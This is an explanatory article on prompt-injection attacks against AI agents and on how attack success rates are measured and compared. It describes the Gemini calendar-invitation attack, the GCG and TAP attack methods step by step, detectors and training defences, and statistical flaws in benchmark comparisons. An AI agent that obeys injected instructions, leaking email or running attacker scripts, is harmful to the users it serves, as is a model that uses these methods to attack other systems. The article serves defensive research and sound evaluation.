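# How attacks on prompt-injection defences are evaluated, and how benchmark comparisons mislead

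## Prompt injection, the defences against it and the attacks used to test them

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker places text in material the model will read, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated this with calendar invitations on Google's Gemini assistants, using the researchers' own accounts. A stranger sends the victim a meeting invitation with an instruction in its title. When the victim asks the assistant about upcoming meetings, the assistant fetches the calendar and the model follows the instruction. In the demonstrations, attacks of this sort opened the windows and switched on the boiler in the user's apartment, deleted appointments and leaked emails. Google received the findings in February 2025 and responded with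 extra confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that look for injected instructions.

An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as functions that read a mailbox or transfer money, and that chooses its next step partly from what the tools return. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tools' output as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) that only formatting markers, not the model's architecture, separate these inputs.

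*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection to older faults in which systems mistook data for commands. Telephone switches once accepted a 2600 Hz tone on the voice line as a command, so people could make free calls using a toy whistle from a cereal box that produced the tone. Databases similarly ran commands contained in user input that had been pasted into queries. Engineers fixed both problems by sending commands and data through separate channels. Much of the work on prompt-injection defences tries to create the same separation in a model that receives both through one channel.

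### Direct, indirect, and jailbreaks

The calendar attack is an indirect prompt injection, a term that Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Not what you've signed up for*. The attacker never talks to the model, and the user is the victim. In a direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types something that overrides the application developer's instructions, for instance to make a shop's chatbot grant a discount. Research on agents mostly concerns the indirect kind, which is usually what "prompt injection" means in that literature.

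A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Chen and colleagues' StruQ paper distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by the number of parties involved. A jailbreak involves only the model's provider and a hostile user, while a prompt injection involves a trusted provider, a trusted application developer and a hostile source of data.

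This matters for defence, because an injected instruction can be perfectly innocent in content. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, give the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to some account: harmless from the account's owner, theft when it comes out of a document. Training a model to refuse toxic requests does nothing here, since only the origin of the text is wrong. (Usage is loose, though. Hines and colleagues call jailbreaks "user prompt injection attacks", and some tools sold as jailbreak detectors also scan for injections.)

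### How the defences work

The easiest defence to deploy changes only the prompt. Spotlighting, from Hines and colleagues at Microsoft, transforms the untrusted text so that the model can tell where it came from, and explains the transformation in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. It has three versions. Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the document. Datamarking replaces every space in the document with an unusual character. Encoding converts the document into a format such as base64, which a capable model can read but which doesn't look like an instruction. In a summarisation test with GPT-3.5-Turbo, delimiting cut the attack success rate (ASR, the share of attacks that succeed) by about half, and datamarking cut it from roughly 50% to about 3%. Encoding cut it to 0% but made GPT-3.5-Turbo worse at ordinary language tasks, so Hines and colleagues recommend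 encoding only for stronger models. They advise against delimiting because the other two versions work better and are also easy to implement, and they note that an attacker who learns the symbols could insert them too.

It is unclear whether the defence works for the reason originally given. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports Google's trials of a variant that inserts a marker every eight characters. The results suggest that the markers mostly just break up the tokens of the phrases that trigger the model.

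Training defences change the model itself. StruQ has a front-end that wraps the prompt and data in reserved tokens and deletes anything in the data that imitates those tokens. The model is then fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples. Half of these are ordinary. In the other half, any example that contains data has an extra instruction hidden in it, and the model is trained to ignore that instruction in its answer.

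SecAlign, a later training method, uses pairs of answers, one that serves the user and one that obeys the injection, and trains the model to favour the first more strongly over the second. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. At first, the simulated injections always came at the end of the data in each training example, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's own request, and the model returned an empty answer. It completed only 15.5% of the user tasks on the agent benchmark *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Moving about half of the injections to the start of the data raised this figure to 84.5%. The first version nevertheless had the better security score, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% against 1.9%.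 Evaluations therefore commonly report utility, the share of ordinary user tasks that a defended system still completes, alongside the ASR.

Detectors screen a model's input without changing the model itself. PromptGuard 2, which Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues describe in *LlamaFirewall* (2025), is a small classifier with 86 million parameters, or 22 million in the fast version. It checks user prompts and tool outputs for explicit jailbreak wording, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. If it flags a web page, the surrounding system drops the page before the agent sees it. How many attacks it catches depends heavily on the threshold. On a private English test set, the larger version caught 97.5% of attacks at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts. An injection that reads like a routine business request may contain no explicit jailbreak wording, so LlamaFirewall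 adds a larger model that audits the agent's reasoning for a change of goal.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) detects injections by running the agent a second time at each step, with the same tool outputs but a neutral prompt in place of the user's task. If an injection has taken over, the agent's next action no longer depends on the user's task, so both runs should produce the same tool call. The system keeps a list of all tool calls from this second, masked run, because the real run may finish part of the user's task before it turns to the attacker's. It raises an alarm when a call in the real run is similar enough to one on the list. A tool call in the masked run is suspicious by itself, but many injections affect the masked run and fail in the real one. Stopping the agent each time would interrupt users' tasks because of attacks that did not work.

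The most restrictive designs fix the plan before the model reads any untrusted data. Debenedetti and colleagues tried a simple form, in which the model first picks the tools that the task needs and the system blocks the others. A request to summarise emails needs only the tool that reads them, so an injected instruction to send one fails because the sending tool is blocked. The filter cannot stop attacks that need only the tools the task already uses (17% of their test cases), and it breaks tasks in which one result determines which tool comes next. CaMeL is more elaborate. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes its tool plan as a program in a restricted subset of Python, with a policy layer that checks each tool call at run time based on where its data came from.

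### What the attacker can see

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access that an attacker can have to the target model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and internal states and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. With black-box access and output scores, the attacker can only send inputs and see the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. With black-box access to text alone, the attacker sees only the model's written output, as an ordinary customer does.

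Anyone can get white-box access to a model with published weights. Hosted commercial models normally return only text. Hofer and colleagues use "black-box" only for this text-only access, so readers need to check what each paper means by the term.

Access to the model is also separate from knowledge of the system around it. Hofer and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the prompt templates and the available tools. They also distinguish an attacker who knows the exact task the user will set from one who must write a single injection for many possible tasks. In the Meta-SecAlign study, the attacker knows the user's prompt but cannot alter it. Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who sees neither the model's inputs nor its outputs and can only plant text in outside sources.

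### Four families of attack

Nasr and colleagues describe most strong attacks as versions of one loop of proposing candidate texts, scoring them against the target, and using the scores to guide the next proposals. The families of attack differ in who or what proposes the texts.

Gradient-based attacks use white-box access to calculate which tokens to change. Nasr and colleagues consider them unreliable on language models because text is discrete and a small change of wording can change the model's behaviour unpredictably. Reinforcement-learning attacks train a second language model to write candidate attacks, rewarding it according to how the target responds.

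Search guided by a language model keeps the attacking model's weights fixed and selects among candidate attacks. The standard example is Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), originally a jailbreak method. An attacker model writes several variations, a filter discards those that are off topic, the target receives the rest, and an evaluator model grades the responses. When Hofer and colleagues adapted TAP to agents, the evaluator graded from 1 to 10, with credit for partial progress, and the attacker model received the grade, the agent's full reply and any tool calls. The search attack of Nasr and colleagues is closer to an evolutionary algorithm, with a language model suggesting the mutations.

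Finally there are people. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, who read the target's replies and tried again.

The two attacks also produce different kinds of text. On the same calendar task, against the same small model, Hofer and colleagues' gradient attack and TAP both made the agent send the email the attacker requested. The gradient attack surrounded the request with unconnected words, names and fragments of code, while TAP produced a fluent notice that claimed administrative authority.

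### The token-forcing loss and one step of GCG

Most gradient attacks descend from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) presented in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. More than thirty descendants appear in *Claudini* (2026), a study of attack algorithms written by AI agents. Nearly all of them minimise the same quantity, the token-forcing loss. The attacker picks a target text, tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$, that the model should produce, and looks for a string of tokens $x$ to add to the input. The loss is

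$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p_\theta\left(t_i \mid C(x) \oplus t_{<i}\right)$$

Here $C(x)$ is the model's full input, including $x$; $t_{<i}$ is the target tokens before the $i$-th; $\oplus$ joins the two; and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to the next token. Suppose the target has two tokens. If the model gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second, given the first, a probability of 0.1, the loss is $-\ln(0.05)$, or about 3.0. If those probabilities rise to 0.9 and 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.33. A loss of zero means the model is certain to produce the target.

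Trying every change to $x$ would take far too long. A string of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of tens of thousands allow hundreds of thousands of single-token swaps. One step of GCG narrows them down:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the token at each position of $x$. This gives a rough estimate, for every position and every token in the vocabulary, of how much the loss would fall after the swap.
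2. At each position, keep the $k$ tokens with the best estimates.
3. Draw a random batch of candidates from these. Each candidate is the current string with one token replaced.
4. Run the model on every candidate and compute its true loss.
5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new string.

The fourth item is needed because the gradient describes an infinitely small change, while a token swap is a jump, so the estimate serves only as a filter. The procedure doesn't compare the winner with the string it replaces, so the loss can go up from one step to the next. Nasr and colleagues report that a standard run takes 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 evaluations for one short string. The older AutoPrompt method differs mainly in picking one position in advance and trying replacements only there. Despite this similarity, AutoPrompt succeeded in 25% of cases and GCG in 88% when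 Zou and colleagues tested forcing exact strings on the open model Vicuna.

GCG was first used for jailbreaks, where it optimises text to make the model begin its reply with a compliant phrase. Prompt injection needs a different target. An attacker targeting an agent wants a tool call, but tool calls are hard to use as targets because they are long and one misplaced bracket makes them invalid. Hofer and colleagues had more success with a plain sentence in which the agent says it will take the action. The loss then measures how likely the agent is to produce that sentence, but the agent can produce it and still fail to carry out the action.

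### Two ways to build a test

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues built for agents that use tools, simulates four environments: an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. Each has a state (an inbox, a calendar, account balances) that tools can read and change. A user task is an ordinary request, such as counting and summarising a day's appointments. An injection task is the attacker's goal, such as mailing a security code to an outside address. A user task and an injection task together make a scenario, the basic test case. Placeholders in the data mark where the attack text goes. They are in places that a third party could plausibly write to and that the agent will read during the user task.

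The benchmark crosses every user task with every injection task of the same environment:

| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

These counts are for the first version. By 2026, Hofer and colleagues reported over 900 combinations and ran experiments on 80 of them, so two results "on AgentDojo" may not cover the same scenarios. After each run, one piece of code checks the environment to see whether the user's task was completed, and another checks whether the attacker's was.

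The simpler kind of test measures only whether the attacker can make the model output a fixed word. The StruQ study used 208 samples from AlpacaFarm, each an instruction with accompanying data. The experimenters ended the data with an order to print "Hacked!" and counted the attack as successful if the model obeyed. They checked the matching responses by hand to remove false positives. The model has no tools or environment and replies only once. Hines and colleagues ran a similar test with a keyword and 1,000 synthetic documents.

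Forcing a model to output a specific word is an attack goal that is easy to test and score. It also suits gradient attacks unusually well, because the attacker knows every token of the target output in advance and can put them directly into the loss. In AgentDojo, by contrast, the agent has to make the right tool calls with the right arguments, sometimes over many steps.

### Defences, attacks and models compared

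People use such tests to rank defences, attacks and models. One can compare defences by holding the model and the attack constant. Debenedetti and colleagues did this by applying four defences in turn to GPT-4o and running the same attack text against each. Nasr and colleagues instead chose the attack that seemed most promising for each of 12 defences, and fully or substantially broke all of them. They followed each defence's original evaluation where they could, and warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences.

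The ranking of attacks can change from one test to another. Hofer and colleagues measured an ASR of 45.2% for TAP and 24.1% for GCG on AgentDojo against the small open model Qwen3-4B. In the forced-word test on a Llama model with StruQ, the order was reversed, with 58% for GCG and 9% for TAP. The model, the defence and the implementations all differ between these studies, so the reversal can't confidently be attributed to the task alone. Neither result shows that one of the two attacks is stronger in general.

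Tables comparing models usually show the results of one attack on many models. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests 13 models from six providers on AgentDojo's four environments to find out whether conclusions about which model is safer hold when the conditions change. Debenedetti and colleagues had earlier found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. They attribute this to weak models often failing at the attacker's task even after accepting the injected instruction. A low attack success rate in such a table can therefore mean either that the model resisted the attack or that it tried to comply and failed.

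## What an attack success rate measures

Hofer and colleagues' figure of 45.2% for TAP on AgentDojo describes one set of runs. People usually want such a figure to support a broader claim, such as that TAP would also do well on untested scenarios, or that one defended agent is safer to deploy than another. In their NeurIPS 2025 position paper, *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when comparing success rates justifies such a claim. Their examples are jailbreaks, but the argument also applies to success rates from other attacks.

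### The probability behind the rate

An attack success rate has to be interpreted in the same way as the result of a drug trial. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those percentages describe the people in the trial. A doctor who calls the new treatment better is making an inference about a wider population of patients, and is also assuming that three-year survival is the right measure, although side effects and cost might matter too. Similarly, an observed attack success rate estimates the probability of success in some wider population of attacks, and anyone who uses it to judge a defence is assuming that this probability is the right measure.

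In the framework of Chouldechova and colleagues, a threat model determines that probability. It has these parts:

- a success criterion, which defines exactly which outcomes count as a success;
- a distribution of attack goals, meaning the population of things an attacker might try to achieve and how often each comes up;
- the conditions on the attacker, such as access to the model, resources and permitted methods.

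An experiment approximates the success criterion with a judge and the distribution of cases with a finite list of test cases. It also relies on a particular code implementation of the attack under the stated conditions.

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote AgentDojo's injection tasks themselves rather than drawing them at random from injections found in real mailboxes. The overall attack success rate gives every scenario the same weight, so in the first version Workspace counts for more than twice as much as Slack because it has more scenarios. An attacker with one particular aim may have a quite different chance of success from the average. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five injection tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. CAISI's *Strengthening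 AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) reports an average success rate of 57%, but some tasks succeeded far more often than that and others far less. Downloading and running a malicious script had a high success rate and would also do serious damage.

Comparisons between categories of attack have the same weakness. Benchmark builders rarely calibrate the difficulty of their test cases across categories, so Chouldechova and colleagues liken these comparisons to setting a novice's test in one subject and a graduate's test in another. If an agent has a higher ASR in AgentDojo's banking environment than in its travel environment, the banking injection tasks may just be easier.

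Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence means that it makes sense to compare the two underlying probabilities. Measurement validity means that each observed rate accurately estimates its own probability, which fails if, for instance, the judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's. Running identical code on both systems doesn't guarantee that either requirement is met. For example, if a developer has trained the newer model on the benchmark, the test no longer measures the same thing for both models.

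Readers can often check coherence from a paper's description of its method if the description is clear. Chouldechova and colleagues found that these descriptions are frequently unclear and that the released code often omits the ASR calculation. A medical journal would not accept a comparison of two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, but the equivalent mistake is common in attack research because papers differ in how many attempts they allow before recording a failure.

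### One-shot and top-1 of K

An attack success rate is usually the share of goals that the attacker reached, and not, as the name suggests, the share of attacks that succeeded. A goal is a harmful request in a jailbreak test or a scenario in a prompt-injection test. The two shares can differ greatly. If people in a contest made 1,000 submissions against 40 scenarios, and 30 submissions succeeded, spread over 20 of the scenarios, the rate would be 3% by submission and 50% by scenario.

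When the unit is the scenario, the paper also needs a rule for combining several attempts. A one-shot rate allows one attempt per scenario. A top-1 of K rate counts the scenario as a success if at least one of K attempts works. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a single attempt succeeds in scenario $i$, and let there be $n$ scenarios. If the attempts are independent, the two rates estimate

$$\text{one-shot} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{top-1 of } K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right]$$

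The term $(1-p_i)^K$ is the chance that all K attempts fail. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. Over 90 attempts, it has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once, although the attack hasn't improved.

Papers calculate "top-1" success rates in different ways. Some use the sense above, in which a different attempt may succeed on each goal. The paper that introduced the jailbreak tool GPTFuzzer instead computes each attack template's success rate over all goals and reports the highest. If one template works on five of ten harmful requests and a second works on only the other five, the first method gives 100% and the GPTFuzzer method gives 50%.

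### Best of 392 against a single output

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a comparison that Huang and colleagues published in 2023. Huang and colleagues had devised a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation (GE), which leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks each token, such as temperature. Raising the temperature makes the model pick unlikely tokens more often. For each request, they sampled eight responses at each of 49 settings, for a total of 392. A scoring model then picked the response that looked most harmful, and a separate judge model decided whether it counted as a success.

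For comparison, Huang and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps on each request and sampled one response to the final string. On Llama 2 13B Chat, GE had an attack success rate of 0.89 and GCG had 0.31. They concluded that GE was the more effective attack.

GE's 0.89 is in effect a top-1 of 392 rate, while GCG's 0.31 is one-shot. If a request gets a harmful answer 1% of the time, sampling it 392 times gives about a 98% chance of at least one harmful answer. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would take 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produces along the way and count a success if any of them works. This would still ignore the computation GCG uses to find the strings. GE may turn out to be the better attack in such a test, but we can't tell from the two published figures.

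Llama 2 is an old model, so its failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. The counting problem still applies to any model whose output varies between runs.

### Plain resampling as a baseline

To check how much of a high success rate comes from repeated tries, researchers can repeat the plain request with no attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing about 50 attempts per request, but they tried each unmodified request only once for their baseline. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline success rate was 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of the same 160 unmodified requests at a temperature of 2.0 and got a top-1 rate of 0.83. The best jailbreak in the original study reached 0.88 ± 0.04 on this model, and most of the others were below 0.6.

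The two studies used different judges, so their results may not really differ by five points, though Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to agree on most answers. At a temperature as high as 2.0, a model can also produce garbled text, some of which a judge may accept as a harmful answer. Some of the 160 requests were so mild that answering them would break no rule.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in their software. They sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each. With one response per request, none of their three judges recorded a success. With 100 responses, the ASR was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge, and an informal check by hand gave about 42%. The effect therefore persists at a normal temperature and under a fairly strict definition of success, but its size depends heavily on the judge.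 The experiment covered only three small open models and 50 requests, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat all of it to see how much the rates vary.

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that anyone who reports a top-1 of K rate for a new jailbreak should show that it beats K plain resamples. They also mention a stronger baseline, the attack from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which randomly changes the prompt on every try. In a prompt-injection test, the natural counterpart to plain resampling would be one simple injection, repeated as many times as the new attack is allowed to try. Without this baseline, a reader can't tell how much of the result comes from the attack's design and how much from its extra tries.

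Allowing one attack more responses than another can reverse their ranking. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on the open model Vicuna: a fixed science-fiction template called DeepInception, and an attack that keeps rephrasing the request. When the template was allowed one response and the rephrasing attack up to 25, the template scored 32% and the rephrasing attack 64%. When both were allowed at most five, the template scored 66% and the rephrasing attack 16%. The second set-up also cut the rephrasing attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

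### Uneven scenarios

Two defences with the same one-shot ASR can have different ASRs over repeated attempts, even when the attempts are independent. In a hypothetical example, both have a one-shot ASR of 10%. Against defence A, each attempt has a 10% chance of success in every scenario. Against defence B, attacks always succeed in one scenario out of ten and never succeed in the other nine. If the attacker gets ten attempts per scenario and needs only one to succeed, the ASR rises to $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, for A but stays at 10% for B.

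The owner of system B can find the scenario where attacks succeed, perhaps one that involves a certain tool, and block it. System A has no single scenario to block, and an attacker who keeps trying will succeed in almost any scenario. But if an attacker had only one try, the two defences would be equally good on this measure.

For a given average one-shot rate, the top-1 rate is highest when all scenarios are equally vulnerable, as under defence A. The function $1-(1-p)^K$ rises steeply at first and then flattens, so extra attempts add little in very vulnerable scenarios, not enough to offset the scenarios where attacks rarely succeed. Putting a published one-shot rate into the formula therefore gives an upper bound for independent attempts, and measured rates can be much lower.

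Published prompt-injection results show this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures for 1, 10 and 100 attempts from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives figures for 1 and 15 attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6's system card includes a test of up to 200 attempts on an agent that operates a graphical interface. The last column of the table below shows the ceiling given by the formula.

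| Test | One attempt | K | Measured, top-1 of K | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Schneier) | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five injection tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |

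For Opus 4.5, the attack success rate is close to the ceiling after ten attempts but far below it after a hundred. A sizeable group of scenarios that resist nearly every attempt could produce this pattern. Similarity between attempts could also produce it, since ten versions of one idea tend to fail together. The published totals don't distinguish between these explanations.

Unevenness also accounts for something odd that Chouldechova and colleagues found when they re-ran the GE experiment. This time they sampled 49 responses from every one of the 49 settings. On Llama 2 13B Chat the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 whatever the setting, except at the highest temperatures, but the top-1 of 49 rate climbed with temperature. Raising the temperature made many requests less likely to succeed on a single try, while it moved others from practically no chance to a small one. The average hardly changed.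 Over 49 tries, however, a small chance is worth a great deal more than none, so the top-1 rate went up. Huang and colleagues had taken the higher rates as a sign that certain settings make models more vulnerable. On this evidence most of the gain came from combining varied output with many tries. (The smaller 7B model did show a clearer rise in its one-shot rate.)

#### Predicting many attempts from few

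Large values of K take a lot of compute to test, so some researchers extrapolate from smaller ones. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* fits the curve $-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$, where $N$ is the number of attempts and $a$ and $b$ are constants, and uses it to forecast success rates from a tenth of the samples. This power law declines much more slowly than the chance of repeated failure in a single scenario with a fixed $p$, which shrinks exponentially with $N$. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains how averaging over scenarios can produce the slower decline. Attacks succeed early in easy scenarios, so after many attempts the remaining failures are mostly in scenarios where $p$ is close to zero. The shape of the curve then depends on how many such scenarios the test set has.

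*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the measured rates follow a clean power law, and attributes an apparent speed-up at large numbers of attempts to the limited size of the datasets. A forecast for 1,000 attempts based on 100 is therefore weaker evidence than a measurement at 1,000.

Where a study has stored many runs per scenario, there is an exact way to get the rate for any smaller number of attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives the formula. If $k$ of $M$ stored runs succeeded, the chance that a random selection of $N$ runs includes a success is

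$$1 - \binom{M-k}{N} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}$$

With one success in 25 stored runs and $N = 10$, this comes to 10/25, or 40%. According to the paper, the result describes an attacker's N attempts only if the runs were different attempts. Sending the same text N times to a model that always gives the same answer counts as only one attempt. An attacker who reads each reply and adjusts the next attempt also breaks the independence assumption, but can do better than the ceiling in the table.

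#### When K is missing or differs

Developers differ in the number of attempts (K) for which they publish results. According to a mid-2026 survey by VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 gave results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark and at 1 and 200 on others. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, and Google published no prompt-injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models.

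Mismatched figures occasionally still support a conclusion. Schneier's page compares GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate of 3.1% on a single attempt with Claude Opus 5's 2.0% within 15 attempts on the same benchmark. Allowing more attempts can only raise the rate, so Opus 5's single-attempt rate is at most 2.0% and Sol's rate within 15 attempts is at least 3.1%. Sol therefore does worse even though the mismatch favours it. In the comparison between GE and GCG, by contrast, the mismatch favoured the attack that won.

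### How much chance there is in a small test

Even a coherent comparison uses a limited number of test cases. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates two sources of random error. Data noise comes from which test cases are in the set, and prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same input. Running each test case many times and averaging the results reduces prediction noise, but reducing data noise requires more test cases.

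The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The textbook interval is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed rate. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many observations approximately follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this method for test sets with fewer than a few hundred items. The problem is clearest when no attack succeeds, because $\hat p$ and the width of the interval are then both zero, which wrongly implies that the defence is certain to stop every attack.

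For test sets of 15 to 100 items, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for a single success rate:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

Hofer and colleagues used 80 scenarios. If an attack succeeds in 8 of them, the observed rate is 10%, and the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 5% to 18%. Two equally good defences could easily produce observed rates of 10% and 15% on separate sets of this size.

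A system can still have a real weakness when no attack in a test succeeds. If the true success rate is $q$, the chance of 80 failures in a row is $(1-q)^{80}$. This chance falls to 5% when $q$ is about 3.7%, which is therefore the upper bound on the true rate at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of scenarios gives almost the same answer. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios, which gives an upper bound of about 2.3%.

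These bounds assume that the scenarios are independent draws from the population of interest, and on AgentDojo they aren't. The 240 Workspace scenarios contain only six injection tasks, so if one task is unusually easy, it affects 40 scenarios. An interval that treats all 240 scenarios as independent will probably be too narrow.

The bounds also hold only for the attack that the testers used. Willison (2026) pointed out that 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection in one case gave no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. By the arithmetic above, 6,000 independent failures would put the bound at 0.05% per attempt, but only for further attempts by similar people using similar methods.

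### Comparing two attacks scenario by scenario

Suppose two attacks run on the same 80 scenarios, and attack A succeeds in 24 (30%) and attack B in 16 (20%). If we treat the results as two separate samples, the 95% interval for the 10-point difference runs from about −3 to +23 points, so B might well be the better attack. This calculation discards information by ignoring that both attacks faced the same scenarios.

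The totals are compatible with very different results underneath. Here are two invented ones:

| | Both succeed | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 15 | 9 | 1 | 55 |
| Case 2 | 4 | 20 | 12 | 44 |

McNemar's test uses only the scenarios where the attacks had different outcomes, and measures whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. In case 1 the split is 9 to 1, and the mid-p version of the test, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends for small paired sets, gives a p-value of about 0.01. A split this uneven would be rare if the attacks were equally strong. In case 2 the split is 20 to 12 and the p-value is about 0.16, which is weak evidence of any difference. A paper that reports only "30% against 20%" doesn't give readers enough information to tell which case applies.

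*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing differences question by question because some test cases are harder than others for every method, and pairing the results cancels this shared difficulty. Pairing helps when the two sets of results are positively correlated. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* notes that if two attacks succeed on opposite kinds of scenario, pairing may show more variance than the separate samples suggest. Finding this pattern is still useful because such attacks would complement each other.

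Statistics of this kind can't fix a comparison between unlike quantities. With enough requests, the gap between GE's best of 392 and GCG's single output would pass any significance test, but it still wouldn't show which attack is stronger.

### What a single success establishes

Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to attacks used as measurements. People also attack systems to find out whether a failure is possible at all. One success is enough to prove that it is, without a distribution of goals or a confidence interval. The success rates that Nasr and colleagues obtained against 12 defences are hard to compare with one another, but each success still showed that the defence in question does not stop every attack.

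One confirmed success shows that the probability of failure was above zero for that model version, with those settings and that attacker's access. Someone should confirm an apparent success by reading the transcript or checking what the agent did, because a search through thousands of responses gives a judge thousands of chances to make a mistake. If the success is real, the defender can study how the injection got through, fix that route and keep the case as a test for later versions.

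Whether one successful attack should stop a deployment depends on facts outside the test. If the agent can empty a bank account and an attacker can easily keep sending injections, one success may be reason enough to withhold the payment tool or require the user's approval. Willison advises against deploying systems in which a prompt injection could do irreversible damage, even after those 6,000 failures. If the agent can only draft text for a person to review, the same success might justify only a bug report.

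A single success doesn't show whether the attack works once in two attempts or once in a million, or whether a rival defence would have stopped it. Someone choosing between two defences that have each failed once still needs the attack success rate against each, measured on the same scenarios with the same number of attempts.

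## How a benchmark decides that an attack succeeded

Two studies can run the same scenarios with the same number of attempts and still report different success rates, because the rates depend on how a judge labels each run. The judge may be a program, a language model or a person. Even a perfect judge would need a definition of success, and papers define it differently.

### What each kind of judge misses

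The simplest judge searches the model's output for a string. In a forced-word test, it searches for the attacker's word, and wrongly records a success if the model mentions the word while refusing the attacker's instruction. When the attacker wants harmful content, no single word indicates success, so some programs search for stock refusal phrases and record a success if they find none. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a keyword judge counting a refusal as a successful attack.

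AgentDojo's code checks can tell that an email went out, whatever the agent claimed to have done. Debenedetti and colleagues chose them over a language-model judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge as well. The drawback is that someone has to write a check for every task and anticipate every way of reaching the goal. In their competition on AgentDojo scenarios, Nasr and colleagues found cases where the automatic check failed, and they had human judges rule on appeals. (Contestants have good reason to appeal against a wrongly recorded failure and little reason to report a wrongly recorded success, so appeals probably correct errors in one direction only.)

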